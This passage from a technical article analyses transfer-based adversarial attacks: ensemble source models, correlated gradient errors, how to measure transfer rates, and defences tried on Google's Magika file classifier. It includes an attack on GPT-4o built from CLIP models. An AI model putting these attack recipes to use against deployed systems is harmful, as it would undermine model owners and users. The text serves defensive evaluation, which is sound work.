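The first and last parts are each the gap between the two risks at a single point. The middle part can't be positive, because $\hat x$ has the highest empirical risk within the budget. This step requires the attack to find the maximum, which PGD doesn't guarantee.

An attack can also have a transferability error of zero and still fail, because even the best perturbation may fool few models if the target shares few weaknesses with the sources.

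### Vulnerability and diversity

With two labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and a squared loss, the population risk splits exactly into a squared mean and a variance. Writing $\bar f(x)$ for the average prediction over all models, Yao and colleagues get

$$TE = L_P(x^*) - \underbrace{\big(\bar f(\hat x) - y\big)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(f_\theta(\hat x)\big)}_{\text{diversity}} .$$

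The first term is constant for a given input and budget, so the error falls when either of the other two rises. These are vulnerability, which is large when the models' average prediction is far from the correct label, and diversity, which is large when their predictions on the adversarial example differ widely. The researchers conclude that an attacker should choose source models that are both strong and diverse, but note that an attacker can't maximise both terms at once.

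The formula is correct, but it only weakly supports the advice on diversity. Its variance is taken over the whole distribution of models, which the attacker doesn't control. Choosing other sources can change either term only by changing $\hat x$.

A higher average loss also doesn't necessarily mean that more models fail. Suppose the correct label is $+1$ and three models all predict $-1$ on one adversarial example. All three are wrong, and the average squared loss is 4. On another example, they predict $-3$, $-1$ and $+1$. The mean prediction is still $-1$, but the variance adds 2.67 to the average loss, raising it to 6.67. The second example therefore transfers better by this measure, even though it fools only two of the three models.

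The upper bound on the error gives better grounds for using different sources. It has two terms. The first is four times a quantity called the empirical model ensemble Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{x,\,y} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, \ell(f_{\theta_i}(x), y)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The random signs divide the sources into two groups, and the supremum looks for the input with the highest loss on one group and the lowest on the other. If such an input always exists, the models are flexible enough that an attack can exploit peculiarities of the ones it has. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues prove that $R_n$ has a limit that falls as the number of sources grows and rises with the size of their weights.

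The second term measures how much the sources' parameters depend on one another. It uses the Hellinger integral, a measure of divergence, to compare their joint distribution with the one they would have if each source's parameters were drawn independently of the others'. The term shrinks as more sources are added and as their parameters become less dependent.

Both terms are necessary. For $n$ identical copies of one model, every input has the same loss on every copy, so the first term is small and keeps falling as the attacker adds copies, even though the extra copies provide no new information. The bound excludes this case by imposing a condition on the joint distribution that exact copies violate.

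The bound holds with a chosen level of confidence, under some further assumptions. The loss must have a maximum, which cross-entropy doesn't, although the researchers say an extension covers losses without one. The main theorem also assumes that the source and target models come from the same distribution over the same parameter space, which in practice means the same architecture. Successive versions of a product often meet this condition better than models from different companies, unless the owner has deliberately trained the new version to differ from the leaked ones. The constants are large, with a factor of 18 under a square root, so for two or three leaked versions the bound probably exceeds the largest possible error. The bound indicates what should help, but an owner can't use it to calculate a risk.

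To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The networks covered every combination of six architectures, three ways of transforming the training images and three penalties on large weights. They then attacked a ResNet-18 using up to 18 of these models at a time, and the success rate consistently rose as they used more models.

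The experiments provide less evidence about diversity. The variance of the predictions was about a tenth of the loss as the attack took more steps, and about a hundredth of the loss as the researchers added models on CIFAR-10. When they added models, the variance sometimes fell while the success rate rose. They conclude that vulnerability accounts for most of the effect. They also describe adding fully connected networks before convolutional ones, so some of the gain may come from the later source models resembling the convolutional target more closely.

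### Correlated errors and diminishing returns

A simpler calculation shows when another source stops being useful. Write the gradient of source $i$ as $s + e_i$, where $s$ is the part it shares with the target and $e_i$ is an error as far as the attacker is concerned, because it raises the loss only on the source. Suppose every error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$. Averaging $n$ gradients leaves $s$ unchanged, while the variance of the averaged error is

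$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big).$$

Only the second part of the sum disappears as $n$ grows. The table gives the remaining variance as a fraction of $\sigma^2$.

| Number of sources | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
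| 8 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With a correlation of 0.5, eight sources reduce the variance to $0.56\sigma^2$, and no number of sources can bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$. Two independent sources would reduce the variance more than these eight do. Adding the second correlated source achieves half of the possible reduction.

Correlation between the sources' errors can decide whether an attack works. In the earlier linear example, the target's boundary was 0.6 away and the budget was 1, so the attack needed a gradient alignment above 0.6. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part and an error of equal size, and the target's error is unrelated to the sources' errors. One source then has an alignment of 0.5 with the target, which is too low. If the sources' errors are independent, two sources reach 0.58, which is still too low, and three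 reach 0.61, which is enough to fool the target. If the sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the alignment never exceeds 0.58, so the attack fails however many sources the attacker uses.

What counts as an error depends on the target. Versions from the same owner may share a quirk that comes from their architecture or preprocessing. If the new version has it too, the quirk belongs to $s$ and helps the attacker. If the owner changes the architecture, the quirk becomes an error common to all the old versions, and averaging can't remove it.

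Measured gradients of separately built image classifiers are much less alike than the figures in this example. Yang and colleagues found average cosines of about 0.006 between the gradients of three or four source networks trained on ImageNet, so they are almost perpendicular. If all gradients have the same length and any two have a cosine of $c$, the average of $n$ of them has a cosine with a new model's gradient of

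$$\frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)c}} .$$

For $c = 0.006$, the formula gives 0.012 with four sources and 0.025 with 20, compared with a limit of 0.077. The attacker would need about 55 sources to get halfway to that limit. Such attacks often succeed anyway, so single-step alignment is evidently a poor guide to the outcome of a whole attack. But the formula suggests why adding very different models keeps helping long after adding similar ones would have stopped helping.

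### Success against the number of sources

Experiments that drew their sources from a pool of 64 public image classifiers give a rough formula for this growth. Over the range they covered, the success rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of sources:

$$\text{success rate} \approx a \ln n + b .$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the target and on the label the attacker wants. Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 16 sources to 32 helps as much as going from one to two. The pool included convolutional networks and vision transformers, and the targets included standard and defended classifiers. The main experiments used targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255, in which the attacker tried to make the target classify the image as a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird.

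The line fits only loosely. Its mean squared error was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 for the five labels, so it typically missed the measured success rate by about 5 to 6 percentage points. The line must also bend eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. In untargeted attacks, the researchers had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see a straight line, because at larger budgets the attack soon fooled the target almost every time. The line appeared with attack methods designed to reconcile conflicting gradients. A plain ensemble attack with momentum also improved as it gained sources, but performed worse.

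For independent sources and smooth losses, standard statistical theory predicts that the distance between the attacker's solution and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the shortfall in loss in proportion to $1/n$. Each doubling of $n$ would then halve the remaining shortfall, so the gains would get smaller each time instead of following a straight line. The derivation also assumes that the gradient is zero at the best point, which is often false in an adversarial attack because the best point tends to lie at the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising. The straight-line formula is best read as a summary of the measurements. It isn't safe to extend it beyond the sizes tested, or to apply it to two or three leaked versions that share an architecture and training set.

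The same pattern held in attacks on chat models that accept images. The attacks were built on 12 public versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, and tested on targets including GPT-4o, a 2024 model. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned the attacker's object for 52% of images when the object was a car and 99% when it was a cat, as judged by another model. These systems are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The results do show that attacks can transfer between models that perform different tasks if the models process images in similar ways.

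### Variants of the attack

Using more source models takes more time and memory, since every step needs a gradient from each. Yang and colleagues note that most attacks therefore use fewer than five, even though many pretrained models are freely available. Researchers have tried to improve transfer from small ensembles by changing how the attack combines the gradients, how much weight each model gets, or which models take part in each step.

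Common-weakness attacks search for a point where the loss would stay high even if the target's loss surface differed slightly from the sources'. Near a peak, a model's loss falls by roughly half the curvature times the squared distance from the peak. The attacker therefore wants a point where every source's surface is flat and that is close to every source's peak, since a new model's peak is then likely to be nearby too.

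In practice, such an attack can visit the models in turn. It takes a small step along the first model's gradient, computes the second model's gradient at the new point, and so on, then uses the total movement as the direction of the main step. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two models at the starting point and $\beta$ the small step size. Averaged over the two possible orders, the movement is approximately

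$$\beta\Big( g_1 + g_2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_x\,(g_1 \cdot g_2) \Big).$$

The last term is absent when the attacker simply adds the gradients. It pushes the image towards places where the two models' gradients agree.

Stochastic variance reduction ensemble (SVRE) also addresses disagreement between the source models by stabilising the gradient from one update to the next. AdaEA, an adaptive ensemble attack, instead adjusts each model's weight according to how much that model contributes.

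Yang and colleagues' selective ensemble attack weights models equally but changes which ones it uses at each step. It picks $m$ models at random from a pool of $s$, averages their logits, and adds the resulting gradient to a running total called momentum, whose sign gives the direction of the step. With four models per step, ten steps and a pool of 20, an attack uses about 18 different models on average but computes only 40 gradients, compared with 200 if it used all 20 models at every step.

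The table compares these methods by their average untargeted success rate against eight target models. The attacks use momentum and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and were tested on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Method | Models per step | What it changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4, always the same | nothing | 72.6% |
| AdaEA | 4 | the weight of each model | 73.8% |
| SVRE | 4 | how the gradients combine | 79.8% |
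| Selective ensemble | 4 of 20, chosen afresh each time | which models take part | 88.4% |
| Plain averaging | all 20 | the number of models | 93.2% |

Access to more models improved transfer far more than a better way of combining four models did. Adaptive weighting improved little on plain averaging, and it took 88.7 minutes, more than twice as long as SVRE (36.8 minutes). The selective attack got about three quarters of the benefit of using all 20 models with a fifth of the computation.

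The gain is smaller if the attack already uses another strong technique to improve transfer. With one method that favours flat regions of the loss, the success rate was 92.9% for the attack built on four fixed models, 95.9% for the selective attack and 97.6% for the attack built on all 20 models. Over eight such techniques, the selective attack's success rate was on average 8.5 percentage points higher than that of the attack built on four fixed models.

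A smaller experiment suggests that it makes little difference whether an attack uses all its models at every step. Against four defended targets, attacks built on three fixed models had an average success rate of 30.8%. Adding a fourth model to the pool, while still using three at each step, raised this to 35.1%. Using all four at every step gave 35.2%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater diversity across steps, which they measure by the cosine between the gradients of adjacent steps. That cosine fell only from 0.0023 to 0.0022, too small a change to explain much. A more likely explanation is that momentum averages the gradients over time. The gradient changes almost completely from one step to the next even when the models stay the same, so the errors from successive steps tend to cancel out. Using a different model at each step adds errors unrelated to the earlier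 ones, which can also cancel out.

An attacker who has only one model can also build an ensemble from it. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample several sets of weights from an approximation of the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of weights is given the training data. A related method continues training one network at a high learning rate and saves its weights along the way. Both methods give the attacker many source models with less computation than training each from scratch, so a single leaked model can be enough for an ensemble attack. However, models saved during one training run share an architecture and a starting point, so their errors are probably more correlated than those of models trained separately.

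### When more sources help little or do harm

A target with a different architecture from the sources is harder to fool. Yang and colleagues used 20 convolutional networks as sources, but two of their eight targets were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. With four fixed sources and momentum, the attack fooled the two undefended convolutional targets 90% of the time on average, and the transformers 53%. With all 20 sources, the averages were 99% and 86%. Adding convolutional sources narrowed the gap considerably, so any errors these networks share had not yet stopped the improvement. The 20 models came from eight families, and an attack built on 20 versions of a single network would probably stop improving sooner.

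Adding a source can also make an attack worse. Suppose the newest leaked version has a gradient alignment of 0.9 with the replacement, and two older versions have gradients that are perpendicular to both. Averaging the newest version's gradient with one older version's reduces the alignment to 0.64, and averaging it with both reduces it to 0.52. In the linear example that requires 0.6, an attack on all three versions fails where an attack on the newest alone would have worked. An attack on several sources divides its perturbation budget among them, and here the part used on the two older versions doesn't help against the replacement.

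An attacker who can query the target can find out which source models should be weighted more heavily. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that computes a perturbation with equal weights, tries it on the target, and adjusts the weights if it fails. In targeted attacks on VGG-19, an older convolutional network, with 20 source models, the success rate was 54% on the first attempt and 96% within 50 queries. Against DenseNet-121, the attack reached a 98% success rate with ten source models. Successful attacks took about three queries per image on average.

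The perturbation budget was 16/255 per image, and the success rate also rose as the number of source models increased from four to ten to 20. A few queries can therefore make up for much of what an attacker doesn't know about the target. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can make a few queries to the replacement model. That attacker could start with the newest leaked version, add the older ones, and use the replacement's answers to decide how much weight to give each.

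## Measuring transfer rates by running attacks

An owner who has kept all the leaked versions can use them to attack a replacement before releasing it and measure the percentage of attacks that work. That percentage depends on which inputs the tester starts with and which attacks they leave out of the count, and published studies make these choices differently.

### The protocol

To test version 3 against an attacker who holds versions 1 and 2, the owner does the following:

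1. Choose labelled inputs that none of the versions trained on, and keep those that all three classify correctly.
2. Fix the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps and, for a targeted attack, the label wanted for each input.
3. Compute one perturbation per input, using only versions 1 and 2.
4. Save the results in a format the service accepts, such as PNG or JPEG.
5. Run the saved files through versions 1 and 2, record which versions each file fools, and discard the files that this attacker wouldn't submit.
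6. Submit the rest to version 3, with the same preprocessing as live inputs, and divide the number of successes by the number submitted.

Testers often skip the fourth step. Attack software works with decimal numbers, but an image file usually stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so saving an image rounds each value by up to half a level. That is about 3% of a budget of 16/255 but 25% of a budget of 2/255. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing them, since a real attacker usually has to send a file.

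In the fifth step, Ding and colleagues generate attacks until 1,000 have fooled the source model, at least one of several source models, or all of them, depending on the attacker they are modelling. This keeps the denominator at 1,000, but the rate doesn't show how many attempts the attacker needed to collect those attacks.

Version 3 should not be used to compute the perturbations. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) tested each step's perturbation on the other models and kept the smallest one that fooled them. Their rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows exactly when to stop, which would require querying the target.

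### How the denominator changes the score

As an example with invented counts, suppose an ensemble attack on versions 1 and 2 produces 1,000 adversarial examples, all from inputs that every version originally classified correctly. Of the 500 that fool both source versions, 300 also fool version 3. Version 3 is also fooled by 45 of the 150 that fool version 1 but not version 2, 50 of the 100 that fool version 2 but not version 1, and 10 of the 250 that fool neither.

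| Denominator | Attacks counted | Successes on version 3 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,000 | 405 | 40.5% |
| Inputs that fooled version 1 | 650 | 345 | 53.1% |
| Inputs that fooled version 2 | 600 | 350 | 58.3% |
| Inputs that fooled at least one | 750 | 395 | 52.7% |
| Inputs that fooled both | 500 | 300 | 60.0% |

Every row uses the same models and perturbations. The cautious attacker has the highest rate but 105 fewer successes than an attacker who submits everything.

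Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) drew this distinction early, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. For each pair of networks, they attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They computed what they called the transfer rate using only images that the source network had classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, and separately reported the error rate on all attacked images.

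Between two Inception v3 networks, the one-step attack had an error rate of 52% before filtering and a transfer rate of 56% after filtering. For an iterative attack that pushed each image towards the label to which the source model assigned the lowest probability, the corresponding figures were 32% and 13%.

Counting only images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it affects the transfer rate in two opposite ways. Excluding attacks that failed on the source usually raises the rate, because those attacks are also less likely to fool the target. Excluding images that the source already misclassified lowers the rate, because another network often gets the same images wrong. The least-likely-label attack fooled the source on almost every image, so there were hardly any failed attacks to exclude. Most of the 19-point gap between its rates with and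 without these exclusions probably comes from the original errors, since an Inception v3 network of this kind misclassified about 22% of unmodified images.

Some studies instead count the inputs that fool both models and divide by all inputs. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues against this, because the joint probability mixes transfer with other things:

$$\Pr[\text{both fooled}] = \Pr[\text{source fooled}] \times \Pr[\text{target fooled} \mid \text{source fooled}].$$

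If an attack fools the source model half the time, and half of those successful examples also fool the target, it scores 25% by the joint measure. An attack that always fools the source and transfers 30% of the time scores 30%, although its examples transfer less often.

Errors on unmodified inputs can distort any of these scores. If the invented test had included another 100 inputs that all three versions got wrong both before and after the attack, the rate for all inputs would have risen from 40.5% to 45.9%, and the cautious attacker's rate from 60.0% to 66.7%, with no change in the models or the attack.

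*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) therefore counts attack success only among initially correct inputs and reports accuracy under attack separately. The two are related by

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{original accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

An attack with a 20% success rate lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 76% and another's from 75% to 60%. A reader who sees only the final accuracies might conclude that the attack worked better on the second model.

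Papers differ on which model must have classified an image correctly for it to count as "initially correct." *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) requires only the target to have been correct. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses three denominators for different purposes: all images, those the target classifies correctly, and those both models classify correctly. In one experiment, a change to the attack lowered its success rate by 16.2 percentage points on all images and by 19.0 points on images the target had classified correctly.

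### Reading a source-by-target matrix

A transfer matrix has one row for each source model and one column for each target. This one gives the transfer rates that Kurakin and colleagues measured with an iterative attack similar to PGD. Networks A and B are both Inception v3 and differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Network C uses a different activation function, and network D is the later Inception v4.

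| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 46% | 45% | 33% |
| B | 41% | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| C | 44% | 44% | 100% | 32% |
| D | 35% | 39% | 37% | 100% |

The diagonal is 100% because the filter kept only attacks that fooled the source. In an unfiltered matrix, the diagonal gives the white-box error rate, which was between 73% and 79% for this attack. Each row shows how well attacks built on one source work on the other networks, and each column shows how often one target fails. Network D is the hardest target for attacks built on any of the other three networks, but attacks built on D transfer about as well as those built on B, averaging 37% for both.

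The entries for A to B and for B to A can differ. One reason is that an input may be closer to one model's boundary than to the other's, as in the earlier linear example. Another is that the filter leaves a different set of attacks to submit for each source. The gap can be large, as it was between the robust and standard models that Fenaux and colleagues compared.

Differences between columns reflect both whether a target shares the source's weaknesses and how hard it is to fool at all. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these factors by dividing the transferred attack's success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. Suppose a transferred attack fools one target 10% of the time and a white-box attack fools it 20% of the time, giving a normalised score of 0.5. A second target with rates of 30% and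 100% scores 0.3. The first target shares more of its weaknesses with the source, but an owner worried about attacks built on leaked versions would still rather deploy it, because fewer of those attacks succeed.

When an owner deploys versions in order, only the matrix entries from earlier to later versions matter to the attacker. An owner who hasn't yet chosen the order needs the whole matrix. An attack built on several versions needs its own row, because the single-source rates don't determine how well a perturbation computed on all of them will work.

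### Sampling error

A rate measured on a sample of attacks has a margin of error. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent attacks, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

A rate of 20% measured on 1,000 attacks therefore has a margin of about ±2.5 percentage points. At 50% the margin is ±3.1, and at 2% it is ±0.9. Halving the margin takes four times as many attacks. Filtering widens the margin because it depends on the number of attacks left. If only 450 of the 1,000 fool every earlier version, the margin at 20% is ±3.7.

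This is enough to cast doubt on small differences between the two directions of transfer. In the matrix above, attacks transferred from A to B 46% of the time and from B to A 41% of the time. Judging by the networks' errors before and after the attack, about 560 of the 1,000 images would have passed each filter. The margin of error on the 5-point difference is then almost 6 points, so transfer may well be equally easy in both directions.

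An owner comparing two replacements can reduce the margin of error by submitting the same attacks to both. With separate sets of 1,000 attacks and transfer rates near 20%, the margin on the difference is ±3.5 points. With a shared set, only the attacks that fool one replacement but not the other affect the difference. If 60 fool only the first and 40 fool only the second, the difference is 2 points, with a margin of about ±2.

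When the owner chooses the candidate with the lowest measured transfer rate, that measurement tends to be lower than the candidate's true rate. If 50 candidate replacements all have a true rate of 20% and the owner tests each with its own 1,000 attacks, the lowest measured rate will be about 17% on average. The owner should measure the chosen version again with new attacks.

The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of inputs, not from retraining the models or choosing different ones. In the experiment with the 16.2-point loss, Jiang and Chen estimated the effect for each of four targets by resampling the images, which gave 95% intervals about 4 to 5 points wide for the easiest and hardest cases. When they resampled the targets instead, to see how far the average would hold for targets in general, the interval was almost 10 points wide. Rerunning the same attack with new random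 seeds gave a much smaller spread, with a standard deviation below 1 point, because the images and models stayed the same.

For the same reason, a test of one old version against one retrained version provides little evidence about retraining in general, however many attacks it uses. A general conclusion requires testing several pairs of versions.

### Why a measured rate is not an area ratio

Compound transferability, as formally defined, is a ratio of areas within $U$, the set of inputs that fool at least one earlier version. A test with real attacks produces a different average. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the attack produces the input $x$, among attacks that fool at least one earlier version, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if $x$ fools the new version and 0 otherwise. The expected rate is

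$$\sum_{x \in U} q(x)\, h(x) .$$

This equals the area ratio if the attack is equally likely to produce every input in $U$. An ensemble attack is more likely to produce inputs that fool several of the source models, because it raises the loss of all of them together.

Ding and colleagues counted an attack in their compound tests if it fooled at least one earlier version, and they found that 90% of these attacks fooled every earlier version. In the earlier example with numbered cells, a third of the union fools both versions, and the area ratio is 0.43. If an attack drew 90% of its inputs from that third and the rest evenly from the other cells, the measured rate would be $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.745$.

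The 90% figure is also why their attackers gained little from caution. If $c$ is the success rate of attacks that fool every earlier version and $r$ is the rate for the rest, the compound rate is $0.9c + 0.1r$, which is at most 10 percentage points below $c$.

More runs of the same attack would give a more precise estimate for that attack, but they would not make the measured rate approach the area ratio. Another attack could score very differently on the same models, as the benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows. They computed every attack on the same ResNet-50, with the same 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of all images that each model misclassified.

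| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| GRA, a more elaborate gradient method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 70.9% |
| DRA, which first fine-tunes the source | 94.3% | 96.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% |

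A test with the plain ten-step attack would suggest that the ViT resists more than nine in ten attacks from this source, but an attacker who fine-tuned the source first would fool the ViT three times out of four. Fooling the source more often does not ensure better transfer, since the ten-step attack transferred worst of the five to every target in the table.

Apart from sampling error, a measured rate is a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve with the same inputs, budget and filter. Ding and colleagues used PGD for their main results because it transferred best of the three attacks they tried, and they call for tests with stronger attacks.

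An owner can tighten the bound by trying several attacks and reporting the highest rate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* applies the same idea to the choice of source model, with a worst-case measure that allows any other detector in the pool as the source.

Default settings can also weaken an attack without the tester noticing. Many attacks randomly resize and pad the image at each step, because this usually helps transfer. Jiang and Chen found that resizing and padding raised the average success rate of attacks built on a standard ResNet-50 from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source model was adversarially trained. A tester who used the adversarially trained source with the default setting would make the target look safer than it is.

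### What must match between studies

Two published transfer rates are comparable only if, among other conditions, the studies used the same goal (targeted or untargeted) and the same filter.

A larger perturbation budget usually helps transfer even after it has stopped helping against the source. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of attacks that fooled the source rose by less than 1%, but the number that transferred rose by more than 20%. But in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a benchmark on medical images, a 16-fold increase in budget raised the average success rate against unseen convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. When a rate is that high at the smallest budget and hardly rises, it is worth checking how often the targets fail without an attack.

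At large budgets, an untargeted attack may succeed just by damaging the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255, or targeted attacks at 16/255, where general damage is unlikely to produce the chosen label. At 4/255, most of the targeted attacks they tried almost never transferred. Random noise of the same size is a useful control. Ozbulak and colleagues applied noise and contrast changes within a large budget of 38/255, and about half of their 19,025 images changed label on at least one of seven models.

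Attacks with the same name can have different settings. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same momentum attack, with the same source and target models, in two public software libraries. It succeeded on 68.6% of images in one and 42.2% in the other. The libraries had different defaults for the number of steps, the step size and the preprocessing. A reader comparing two studies could easily attribute a 26-point gap like this to a better defence.

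Restricting a test to images that every model classifies correctly excludes mistakes the models made before the attack, but it makes the test set depend on the models. Ozbulak and colleagues used seven models, including AlexNet, an old and fairly inaccurate network, and all seven correctly classified only 38% of the ImageNet validation images. Another group of models would leave a different and perhaps harder set of images.

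The transfer rate also depends on which of the remaining images are used. Ozbulak and colleagues report that transfer success can differ by up to 12.5% between random samples of 1,000 images, but that is an extreme case, and two such samples would normally differ by less than 5 points. Choosing images non-randomly is a greater risk. In their tests, attacks on images that changed label under noise or contrast changes transferred far more often than attacks on the other images.

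Two source models with the same architecture can give very different transfer rates. Jiang and Chen used several versions of ResNet-50 to craft attacks on a Swin transformer, all with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Attacks from the standard version succeeded 41.2% of the time. The rate was 88.4% for a version adversarially trained against tiny perturbations of 0.5/255, and 44.4% for one trained against 8/255. Studies that describe their source only as "ResNet-50" may therefore not be comparable. Even the standard version is ambiguous, because a widely used software library has replaced its pretrained ResNet weights with more robust ones, as Wang and colleagues point out.

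**Target models.** A study's average transfer rate depends on which target models it includes. In the benchmark table, the momentum attack fooled VGG-16 four times as often as the ViT, so a study with more transformers among its targets would report a lower average for the same attack.

An owner can avoid most of these problems by including a baseline in the same test. If a specially trained replacement has a transfer rate of 20%, the useful comparison is with the rate for an ordinary retrained version, measured with the same attacks on the same inputs.

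## How far ordinary updates separate two versions

Attacks on Magika, a production file-type classifier, give a useful measurement of that baseline because the source and target were versions of the same model. Nasr and colleagues tested attacks on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types that Magika recognised at the time. They limited the number of bytes the attacker could change, and counted an attack as successful if the target assigned the file to a wrong type.

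The researchers assume an attacker who knows Magika's architecture and training procedure, but not the deployed version's parameters, random choices or secrets. This attacker can train source models, which the researchers call substitutes, on similar data. The researchers collected 20 million files for this purpose.

### Retraining with a new seed

The attack fooled a model with known parameters on 90% of the files by changing ten bytes in each. When Nasr and colleagues computed the changes on one model and tried them on another with different initial weights and a different order of training data, the success rate fell to 35%. The sampling margin on the 35% is about ±2.8 points for the choice of files alone. Elsewhere the paper reports 90% success on the known model with only five changed bytes, so the actual drop at ten bytes may be larger.

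Ding and colleagues had inferred from support vector machines that a new seed was unlikely to separate two networks. In this test, a new seed stopped about three in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But this protection depended on the attacker having only one source model. Adding a second improved transfer considerably, and with many source models the success rate approached that of an attack on the target itself.

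If an owner retrains with a new seed after every leak, the attacker gets the same kind of ensemble without having to train it. Later replacements are therefore probably less protected than the first.

### Changing the architecture or the preprocessing

An attacker with only the public model had to change more bytes to succeed when the private model also had a different architecture. Nasr and colleagues then trained substitute models with random designs. These had one to four convolutional layers, filters 8 to 16 bytes wide and one to four fully connected layers, and each had to reach at least 95% accuracy. Attacks built on more of these substitutes transferred better, though the researchers say this can't guarantee success against an owner with a lot of computing power. All the designs were variations on Magika, so the result doesn't cover an owner who switches to a different kind of network.

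The private model can also read different parts of the file. The owner secretly shifts Magika's three 512-byte blocks by up to a few hundred bytes and changes their lengths, keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. The private model may then never read a byte that the attacker changed, in which case the change has no effect.

Changing the positions at which the model reads the file sharply reduced transfer from a single substitute model. Success rose above 90% when the attacker used a large enough ensemble, with each member reading the file at different random positions. The largest ensembles had 4,096 members. An attacker who first used queries to narrow down the positions needed less computation, but still more than against a model that differed only in its seed.

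This secret is weak because a rough guess is nearly as good as an exact one. If the attacker's guess for a 512-byte block is off by ten bytes, the two blocks still share 502 bytes. A large collection of random guesses will include many that are close.

### Training the versions apart

Adversarial training makes Magika less accurate on unmodified files. Nasr and colleagues trained a private model to classify files correctly even after an attack computed on the public model had changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Accuracy on unmodified files was 99% without this training, 97% when the training used attacks of up to 10 bytes (about three times as many errors), and below 90% when it used attacks of up to 15.

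The private model resisted attacks up to the size it had trained on, but the success rate of larger attacks rose to nearly 100%. An attacker can also train substitutes in the same way, and the researchers did not pursue this defence further.

Another defence trains one model's gradients away from the other's. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, proposed this for companies that publish a small model for phones and keep a large one on their servers. They call it similarity unpairing. The owner keeps the private model's parameters $\theta$ fixed and fine-tunes the public model's parameters $\theta'$ to minimise

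$$L(\theta', x, y) + \lambda \, \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta', x, y)\big).$$

The first term keeps the public model accurate. The cosine is the gradient alignment between the two models, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gets. In tests on image classifiers, Hong and colleagues found that attacks from the fine-tuned public model transferred 50% to 80% less, and that query attacks that used this model as a guide needed two to ten times as many queries. (The abstract gives larger figures, up to 90% and 10 to 100 times.)

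For Magika, ten epochs (passes through the training data) of this fine-tuning reduced transfer from the public model alone without noticeably reducing that model's accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the defence can fine-tune more copies with the same loss, and attacks built on an ensemble of these copies needed far fewer changed bytes to reach 90% success. Unpairing separates one pair of models but doesn't prevent an attacker from building others whose gradients are closer to the target's.

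The owner also has to unpair the public model before publishing it, because attackers can keep any earlier copy. Google had already published Magika when the study began. An owner in that position would instead have to fine-tune the private model, which is the version that has to stay accurate.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Google deployed a defence that combines a private preprocessing step with a very large number of possible secrets. It borrows part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes by repeating a short series of operations, called a round. Nasr and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

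1. Cut the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
2. Apply one round of AES to each block, using a secret key.
3. Train the private model on the scrambled bytes, and scramble every incoming file in the same way.

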